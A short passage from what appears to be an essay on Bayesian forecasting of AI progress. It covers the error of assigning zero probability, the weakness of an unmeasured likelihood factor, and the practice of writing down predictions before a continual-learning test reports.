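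The opposite error is to rule something out completely. If Bar-Hillel gave zero probability to any program ever working out what "the pen" meant, no evidence could have changed his mind, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

The weakest part of the method is the factor of four, which nobody has measured. A forecaster who chooses the factor after seeing the result can reach almost any conclusion. The best protection is to write it down first. For instance, before the results of a long test of continual learning come in, people who hold the plateau view and people who hold the broad-training view could each state the probability that a model will still be improving at its job after six months. If both groups say 50%, the result shouldn't change anyone's forecast.
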